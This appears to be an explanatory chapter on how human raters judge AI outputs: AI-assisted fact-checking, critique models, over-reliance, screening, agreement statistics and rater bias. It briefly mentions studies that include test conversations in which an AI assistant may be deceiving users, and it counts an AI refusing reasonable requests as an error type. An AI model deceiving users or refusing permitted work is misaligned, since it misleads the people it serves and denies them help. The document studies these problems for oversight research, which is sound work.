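If an AI system can do the whole check, developers have to decide where people are still useful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

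The raters in the experiment came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants, and had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web and saw the full answer around each sentence. They needed the full answer for sentences such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which can't be checked without knowing which elements are meant. In the first round, 475 people worked without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

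The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (now obsolete) trained on human demonstrations. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 33 usable runs split 20 to 13, the confidence is 0.61.

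Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote reached 80.6%, a modest gain, since people tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. (An appendix gives this figure as 84.7%, with no explanation for the difference.) The AI checker reached 87.7%. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the raters, because it always counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong.

The raters were still useful where the checker was less confident. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI verdict for the other 1,638. This raised total accuracy to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

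The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the result, give or take a sentence:

| Sentences | Number | Correct, AI alone | Correct, people on the uncertain ones | Correct, people with evidence on the uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,513 (92.4%) |
| AI confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 237 (84.5%) |
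| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last column comes from a later round, in which raters saw search results and selected quotations. Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for it, which differs from 91.2% because of rounding.

In the unassisted version, people raised the number of correctly judged sentences by about 31. They could not have improved on the AI for the 1,638 sentences where it was confident, because their majority vote was right on only about 82% of those. The table also shows that the AI was confidently wrong on about 125 sentences, which the method does not send to people, so even perfect raters on the other 280 would have brought overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

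The method depends on the checker being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to exaggerate a gain. The exaggeration is probably small, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with new ratings of the same sentences.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

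To find out how best to help raters with the uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues divided them into ten groups. One group worked without the checker's output. The others saw different parts of it: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One of these groups saw a simple debate made up of two outputs, one with an argument that the sentence was accurate and the other with an argument that it was not.

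Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The reason becomes clearer when the sentences are divided by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
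| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of 45% is not in the published text but follows from the others. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so if w is the missing accuracy:

0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × w = 69.8, which gives w ≈ 45

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained almost 15 points when the AI was right and lost more than 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right more often than wrong, so a small overall gain remained, but it was not statistically significant. Researchers call the loss over-reliance, meaning that people accept AI errors they would have avoided alone. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance, even though that confidence was always low on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. With a verdict alone, the drop was not quite significant.

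Quotations let raters draw their own conclusions. They remain useful when the AI's conclusion is wrong, since the quoted text may still be correct and relevant. Search results without selected quotations had almost no effect (68.7% overall), so the quotations seem to have helped because the AI picked a few relevant passages from a long list. The debate didn't mislead raters, but it didn't help them either, perhaps because it gave them twice as much to read as any other version.

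This explanation is plausible, but the ranking of the forms of assistance is less certain. Evidence beat the baseline with a p-value of 0.023. Even if none of the nine forms had any effect, at least one would produce a p-value that low about one time in five, assuming independent tests. Evidence was not significantly better than most of the other forms. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts on sentences that the AI got wrong is much better established, with p-values below 0.001.

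Raters over-relied on the AI even though every version warned them that the information could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters then did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Jain and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Rating software could easily require this, and it would leave a record of how often the advice changed a verdict, and in which direction.

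### What changed with practice

The 91.3% result may also partly reflect practice. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. The raters had evidence, and many also had practice, while the first-round raters they were compared with had no practice.

A later round separates the two influences better. By then, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain ones they reached 74.1%, slightly more than less practised raters had managed with evidence. The researchers again gave some raters evidence and others the full output of the checker:

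| Practised raters on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest assistance significantly reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help, so much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

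Developers who work with the same raters for months should therefore test assistance on those raters, and repeat the test as the raters improve. A small unassisted group is enough to show when the help has stopped working. Without that group, developers could mistake the raters' own progress for the effect of the tool. Raters also took longer with every version of the assistance than without it.

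### AI-written critiques

Another form of help is a critique, which points out errors in an answer without necessarily giving an overall verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of computer code.

Training a critic requires examples of known errors. The researchers had raters insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The raters also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so that the bugs weren't too easy to find. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, using the description of the bug to check which critiques identified it. The researchers trained the critic on these comparisons with ordinary RLHF.

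CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced raters did, although the raters had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also complained about trivial matters and reported bugs that did not exist. Finding more real problems generally meant inventing more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

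reward model score + k × number of passages criticised

A higher k produces longer critiques, which list more real errors but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of k would be best for raters.

In the test of teamwork, raters received the AI's critique as a draft they could edit. Their final critiques covered serious problems more fully than those of raters working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the AI's. They were no more complete than the AI's, which fits the fact that raters often deleted comments but rarely added any. Raters mainly filtered out false alarms, so they were likely to miss any bug that the AI had missed.

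The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", mostly for tasks other than code. When the critic flagged a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 24% figure covers only the "flawless" answers that the critic had flagged, so it does not mean that 24% of all "flawless" answers were bad. Persuasion may also explain some of the difference. A critique states a conclusion, as the verdicts in the Google DeepMind experiment did, and no gold label showed how often the reviewer was right to agree. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more errors would lead to better models, and warned that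 critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

### Newer tests of assisted rating

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result of the Google DeepMind experiment extends to other kinds of task. One of the researchers behind that experiment led the project. The team collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, long reading passages, expert-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. On most of the items, people answered a question themselves instead of checking an existing answer. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were again from Prolific, this time from a group with experience of evaluating AI.

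Excluding one set of factual questions on which the AI scored 98.3%, the AI was 68.9% accurate, compared with 49.9% for the raters' majority vote. Sending uncertain items to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study had almost no chance of detecting so small an effect, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

The method worked less well here for several reasons. GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly, and for deception no better than chance. Where the AI was least sure, people did no better than it did (35.2% against 37.7%), whereas in the Google DeepMind experiment they were almost 11 points ahead. Xu and colleagues also set their thresholds on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, which is a stricter test. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have raised accuracy only to about 78%.

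On the least certain items, Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. They describe this as over-reliance. It was milder than in the earlier experiment, since average accuracy did not fall on the items that the AI got wrong. Raters tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, which was sometimes correct.

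In another method, similar to claim-by-claim checking, the AI broke each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. On questions that required a web search, the accuracy of the raters' majority vote rose from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. These figures come from only 20 questions. The researchers also say in one place that raters saw the AI's proposed answers and in another that they did not, so the result is hard to interpret as evidence about over-reliance. The method failed completely at detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI broke down the gardening advice and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

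The raters in this project were not experts, and their instructions allowed them to consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. Some of the "human" answers may therefore have come partly from other models. Anyone who tries to collect unassisted ratings now has the same problem, which makes comparisons between people and machines harder to trust.

Better displays may also help. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for reviewing AI-written explanations alongside automatic quality scores. In a controlled study with a short, timed task, participants found more problematic explanations with this tool than with a simpler one. That is useful when people have many texts to review, but the study didn't test whether a model trained on their verdicts would be more truthful.

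### Beyond single sentences

Jain and colleagues checked sentences instead of whole answers because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences. But an answer made up of accurate sentences can still mislead if it leaves out an important exception, and two sentences that each look reasonable alone can contradict each other. Overall accuracy also counts accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one as equal mistakes. Accepting a false sentence is usually worse for training because it rewards the model for a falsehood, so developers should also report the false positive rate.

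The gold labels were human judgements too. The researchers reviewed some and found them very accurate, but even a few wrong labels matter when the systems being compared differ by one or two points. If the trained raters and the Prolific raters tended to misread the same sources, the labels would also favour people over the AI. The problem will grow as AI checkers improve, since a disagreement with the gold label will more often mean the label is wrong.

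None of these fact-checking experiments tested whether raters can follow an argument with several steps. Two true claims joined by an unjustified "therefore" could pass a claim-by-claim check, so raters still need to label the reasoning separately.

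## Selecting raters and measuring whether their judgements are reliable

In the first round of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the average rater was wrong about one sentence in four. Developers who train models on human verdicts need to know their own raters' error rate and want to reduce it. To do both, they have to test raters before and during the work, and have more than one person judge some of the items.

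### The procedure in order

1. Recruit people whose knowledge suits the material.
2. Train them on the instructions, with worked examples and a way to ask questions.
3. Screen them on items with gold labels (verdicts that somebody has established with more care than usual), and admit those who pass.
4. Mix further gold-labelled items into the ordinary work, so that raters can't recognise a check.
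5. Give a random share of the items to two or more raters, and a few items to the same rater twice.
6. Have a more experienced person settle disagreements, but keep the original verdicts.
7. Retrain or remove raters who do badly on the checks, or give their verdicts less weight.

Training raters helps but doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, gave its data supplier written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but still found significant disagreement between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. New raters also need time to adjust. Lambert says the first weeks of a typical six-week contract are for calibration, and developers should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

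*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard measures for screening raters, agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. Agreement with experts is safer, because a rater who is right when the other raters are wrong will look unreliable on the first measure.

A screening test also selects only for the skills it measures. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking answers, with a guideline of 75% agreement for each. They scored candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt comfortable judging. No part of the test specifically measured checking facts or following an argument, so passing it is weak evidence of skill at either.

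### The screening for PRM800K

Before the second and much larger phase of OpenAI's PRM800K project, Lightman and colleagues tested every rater's ability to spot incorrect steps with 30 screening questions. They had marked which steps a rater could reasonably label as incorrect, and they admitted only raters who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time.

Thirty questions give a rough estimate of a rater's ability. If each question counts once, the pass mark is 23 correct answers. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% will pass 28% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 80% will fail 24% of the time. The screening therefore keeps out people who can't do the task, but it can't reliably separate adequate raters from slightly inadequate ones.

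Continued checking partly makes up for this. In each of the ten rounds of data collection, the researchers chose 10 to 20 problems as checks and gave them to raters at random. They removed raters whose work fell too far in quality, and wrote teaching material for the others based on common mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, but used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. They discarded labels from quality-control questions and from tasks the rater had been unable to complete, so the reduction of about a quarter is not an error rate.

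The checks tested whether raters marked the faulty steps. This is better than counting all steps equally, because 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K were correct. A rater who approved every step in a representative sample would have scored about 73%, almost enough to pass. Developers should include many wrong answers in the checks and report separately how often each rater accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

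### Four measures of agreement

Gold labels are expensive, so most projects also measure how often raters agree with each other. Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 reasoning steps:

| | Second rater passes the step | Second rater fails the step |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes the step | 90 | 4 |
| First rater fails the step | 4 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the verdicts match, here 92%. It does not correct for matches that happen by chance.

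Cohen's kappa does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Both raters pass 94% of the steps, so they would both pass a step 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

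Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in one of them. Here, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

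The expected disagreement is the rate at which two verdicts would differ if all 200 verdicts were paired at random. Here it is 0.113, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or 0.29.

The results would be much closer if half of the steps were faulty:

| Measure | Both pass 90, both fail 2, split 4 and 4 | Both pass 46, both fail 46, split 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
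| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When almost every step passes, raters often agree by chance. Two people who each passed 94% of steps at random would agree 88.7% of the time. The raters agreed only 3.3 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 11.3, and kappa is the ratio of these two numbers. AC1 uses a low estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates, so it counts most of the raters' matches as agreement beyond chance.

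Statisticians call a low kappa despite high agreement the kappa paradox. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of raters labelled 485 reviews and agreed on 95% of them on average. Kappa indicated only moderate agreement, while AC1 was 0.945. The researchers advise reporting kappa alongside percentage agreement and a measure such as AC1. They also use a common scale that describes values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" and values above 0.80 as "almost perfect". On this scale, the agreement in the first table is fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1.

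Neither description is very useful without the table. When one of these raters fails a step, the other fails it only a third of the time. That is poor agreement if the labels are meant to find errors, and kappa is then the better warning. AC1 is a useful correction when somebody wants to dismiss the raters for a low kappa even though they had few faulty steps to agree on. Kappa is also unstable with so few faulty steps. If the second rater had passed one of the two steps that both raters failed, kappa would have dropped from 0.29 to 0.13.

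A project should therefore publish the full table of verdicts, the percentage agreement, kappa and AC1, and the agreement on faulty items alone. It should also give the number of items and a confidence interval. To estimate an agreement rate of about 73% to within 3 points, it needs around 850 comparisons judged by two people.

Alpha is convenient for larger groups because it allows for missing ratings. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024) used kappa for pairs and alpha for three or more raters for this reason. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used alpha because each rater saw only some of the questions. Alpha was near zero for the single-choice judgements, which the researchers attribute largely to one answer being much more common than the others. Alpha therefore has the same problem as kappa with lopsided data.

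For scores from 0 to 4, projects often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 0 and 4 as much worse than one between 0 and 1 (16 times worse with quadratic weights). This makes sense only if the scale runs from bad to good. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) includes a scale that runs from "Below Target" to "Above Target", and notes that an ordinal weighting doesn't strictly suit it because both ends are failures.

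### Agreement in published projects

| Project | Between whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters, who supplied no training data | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Raters | 72% |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Raters and researchers | About 63% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | Raters, at first | Weighted kappa 0.472 |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | Raters, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.793 |
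| HelpSteer3-Preference | Raters, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |

The percentages and the kappas are on different scales because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to about 0.26.

In the InstructGPT project, the raters who had passed the screening test agreed with each other less than those who had never taken it, so screening doesn't necessarily raise agreement. The screening may still have worked, since the researchers wanted people who would notice sensitive content, and the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty.

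Anthropic selected raters less strictly for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers supposed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges. They looked at the most productive raters, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter raters by agreement, which they later measured at 63% and described as poor.

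They also told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. Anybody who reuses this dataset should treat its labels as preferences, not as judgements of factual correctness.

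The high values for the HelpSteer datasets should be read cautiously for a different reason. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had three people rate each response, added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Their supplier clarified the instructions for unusual cases and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the scores were still too far apart. Together, the filters removed about half of the ratings.

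Some of the improvement is probably real, because clearer instructions help people agree. But keeping the most similar ratings would raise agreement even if the raters had been guessing. If five people each flip a coin to choose "correct" or "incorrect", at least three will always match, so a project that keeps three matching verdicts will report perfect agreement on random answers. The kappa of 0.793 measures the consistency of the published data, while 0.472 is a better guide to how well people agree when they apply such criteria independently. Coherence, the attribute closest to logic, rose from 0.169 to only 0.428 after all the filtering.

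### Why a majority can still be wrong

Agreement between raters is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two raters believe that the first Moon landing was in 1968, they will agree with each other when they accept an answer that gives that date and when they reject one that correctly says 1969, and both verdicts will be wrong.

The same condition determines how much developers gain from a majority vote. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

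0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.90

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five raters are right. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were almost this accurate (75.1%) and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, but the majority judgement was only 80.6% accurate.

There are two likely reasons. Some items may be much harder than others, so that the raters have little more than a coin flip's chance on them. Other items may be misleading, for instance because the first search result is wrong, and most people then make the same mistake. Either could produce a figure close to the one in the study:

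| How accurate a single rater is | Average | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every item | 75% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 95% on half the items, 55% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% on four-fifths of the items, 15% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 80% |

These cases are invented, but the last column is useful in practice. Extra raters slowly resolve hard items, but on misleading items they only make the wrong verdict look more certain. To find out which problem they have, developers can collect many more ratings on a small sample. If accuracy against gold labels stops rising as ratings are added, they need better evidence or more knowledgeable raters rather than more ratings.

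In their early RLHF project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have reached 81%. The researchers were an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, because they noticed things they had missed or some persuaded others.

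### Estimating how far to trust each rater

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates raters' reliability from the ratings themselves, without gold labels. For step labels it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each step as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater passes sound steps and fails faulty ones, and how common faulty steps are.
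3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each step is faulty.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that the method estimates that Ana judges 90% of steps correctly, sound or faulty, while Ben and Carl each judge 60% correctly. Ana fails a step that the other two pass. The chance of these three verdicts is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the step is faulty, and

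0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is sound.

If half of all steps are faulty, the probability that this step is faulty is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so Ana's judgement overrides the other two. If only 6% of steps are faulty, the probability is 20%, and the step passes. The method also makes use of one-sided raters. If someone fails almost every step, their "fail" is weak evidence that a step is faulty, but their rare "pass" is strong evidence that it is sound.

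The basic method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, so it doesn't allow for items that mislead many raters in the same way. The PRM800K solution about coloured balls, which counted five exchanges instead of ten, could be such an item. If most raters accept solutions like this and one careful rater rejects them, the method will estimate that the careful rater is unreliable and give that person's judgements less weight on other items too. The method also ignores differences in difficulty between items, which tends to make its probabilities too confident.

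Estimating each rater's reliability takes a fair number of ratings from that person. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, and Wang and colleagues say that individuals rarely judged the same sets of responses. In such a dataset, the estimates for many raters would be based on little evidence.

Developers can reduce these problems by including gold-labelled items and keeping those labels fixed during the calculation, so that the careful rater gets credit on at least those items. Developers can also apply the estimated weights when they train the reward model, instead of settling on a single verdict first.

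### Asking the same rater twice

Raters who change their own verdicts from one day to the next can't be expected to agree with other raters. Developers can measure a rater's consistency by showing some items again after a delay. In the drug discovery project, raters gave exactly the same answer to 82% of duplicated questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

Preferences may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

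The study was about personalisation, not correctness. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant, and people chose the one they preferred. Their willingness to have an assistant mention their job or hobbies could easily change in three days, whereas the date of a past event would not. A switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat the choice. With only 75 repeats, the margin of error is at least 10 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

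The researchers considered slight preferences too inconsistent to use and based their reward model on the strong ones. Excluding slight preferences is reasonable for matters of taste, but for factual questions it could discard the hardest and most useful cases, so it would be better to ask raters to check those cases again.

Consistency, like agreement, is easy to mistake for accuracy. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass a retest perfectly.

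### Expertise, time and pay

Developers can match raters to prompts by removing unsuitable prompts or by recruiting specialists. Wang and colleagues removed programming prompts from HelpSteer2 because their raters lacked the expertise to judge them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they kept such prompts and recruited specialists. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

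After filtering, agreement was almost identical on science (0.894), code (0.897) and general tasks (0.896). We can't tell from this how much the specialists' knowledge helped, because no generalists judged the same science and code tasks. A small trial with both groups and gold labels would show whether the specialists were worth the extra expense.

The company that manages the raters can also affect the results. One supplier handled the general, science and code tasks, where raters mostly called an answer "better". Another handled the multilingual tasks, where slight preferences and overall ties were more common. The researchers suggest that the first supplier may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers were more alike. Unless both suppliers' raters judge some of the same tasks, nobody can tell whether a difference comes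 from the languages or the companies.

Participants in the fact-checking study completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round and an average of 13.0 an hour in the last. Jain and colleagues attribute the unassisted raters' improvement between those rounds to practice, but taking longer over each sentence may also have contributed. The evidence for this is weak because the later speed is an average over four groups, three of which also had AI output to read.

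A tight time limit would penalise raters who look things up. Developers could instead investigate unusually fast work and limit how many ratings they use from each person. Jain and colleagues used only the first 28 ratings from each participant in the first round, so that fast raters could not dominate the data.

Paying raters by the task also rewards speed. In the study of directional preferences that paid one cent per comparison, a rater would have to finish a comparison every 2.6 seconds to earn $14 an hour, the rate in the memory study. Anthropic's researchers found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, but the platform where they paid by the task produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of their dataset.

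Bonuses for accuracy have had little effect. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' pay for accurate work, unassisted raters' overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences went from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Raters with AI assistance did not improve. Most of the raters were probably trying already, and money doesn't help someone who can't find the right source. Paying enough to keep good raters for several months may achieve more, since they improve with practice.

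### Raters who use AI themselves

Developers who pay for human judgement may now receive a language model's judgement instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share is probably higher, because some use goes unnoticed, and researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%). Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

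Researchers who had noticed AI use most often mentioned two signs, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work (63.6% each). Both signs are uncertain, as are automatic detectors, which only five researchers had used. Common precautions were warnings and attention checks, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. After finding suspected AI text, 56.8% excluded it and 13.6% kept it without special treatment.

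The survey covered written answers. Ratings are harder to check for language model use, because a click on "Answer A is better" has no writing style. Developers can ask for a short written reason, as the HelpSteer3 project did, but a model can write that too. The project encouraged web searches and prohibited language models, a rule that is getting harder to enforce because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results.

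Secret AI use makes raters' judgements less independent, though it doesn't necessarily lower their accuracy. In the fact-checking study, the AI checker was right more often than the average rater, so a rater who copied it would do well on gold-labelled items. But if five raters consult the same model, they make the same mistakes, and their five votes contain little more information than one. They will also agree closely with each other, and because the Dawid-Skene method estimates reliability from agreement, it will give them extra weight.

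Developers can check whether raters are using language models by including gold-labelled items that popular models are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes a particular model's mistakes, and few of the mistakes that people usually make, has probably been using that model. One match is not proof, and some raters would lose their income over a false accusation, so it is safer to repeat the test under supervision before removing anyone. Developers can also allow AI help openly and record what each rater saw, so that they at least know which verdicts are independent.

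## Finding the systematic errors in rater judgements

Raters can make the same mistakes even if they never consult the same AI model. For instance, most of them might find a confident answer more believable than a hesitant one. Agreement rates and retests don't reveal such a bias, so developers have to look for it directly.

### Shared errors and random ones

Suppose answer A is true, answer B is false, and 80% of attentive raters choose A. If 40% of the raters click at random, A still gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68% of the votes. If the same 40% always choose B because it sounds more confident, A gets only 0.6 × 80%, or 48%.

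Random clicking shrinks the majority for A but can't reverse it, whereas the raters' shared preference for confidence reverses it. In a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, random clicking would cut A's lead in score from 1.39 to 0.75, while the shared preference would give B the higher score.

Developers can detect an error that raters share by changing one feature of an answer without changing its correctness. Answer C in the Moon landing example gives 1991 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. One version could say "I think the Wall fell in 1991, so perhaps 22 years", and another "The Wall fell in 1991, so the answer is definitely 22 years". Each rater sees one version, chosen at random, and marks any factual errors. If fewer raters mark the date as wrong in the confident version, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, then the confident tone made raters more likely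 to miss the error.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate a feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. They compared the two rewritten versions so that the model's incidental changes would affect both. Even so, their example of added length turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into one that also mentions cortisol and 30 minutes of daily activity, so someone has to check that both versions still make the same claims.

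### What overall scores leave out

The most detailed study of these errors is now three years old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well an overall quality score reflects ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that a chatbot shouldn't make, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
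- wrong format or length
- irrelevant content
- factual error, whatever the request said
- inconsistency with the request, for example a summary that changes a figure in the article
- self-contradiction

Four AI models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers added human-written versions. One group of raters from Prolific marked whether each type of error was present. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers collected 4,440 judgements of 900 texts, including quality checks.

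Agreement between raters, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Raters can spot a refusal without the research needed to check a fact. Most verdicts were "no error", which tends to raise AC1, so 0.64 probably overstates how well raters agreed on factual errors.

Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Each error type's weight shows how far the score is expected to fall when that error is present, and Lasso sets a weight to zero if it adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The types with zero weight were very rare, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

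A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed the errors and forgave them, or that they never noticed. The second explanation is likely, because the error-checkers were told to use Wikipedia or Google, whereas the people giving overall scores were asked how happy they would be to receive the answer.

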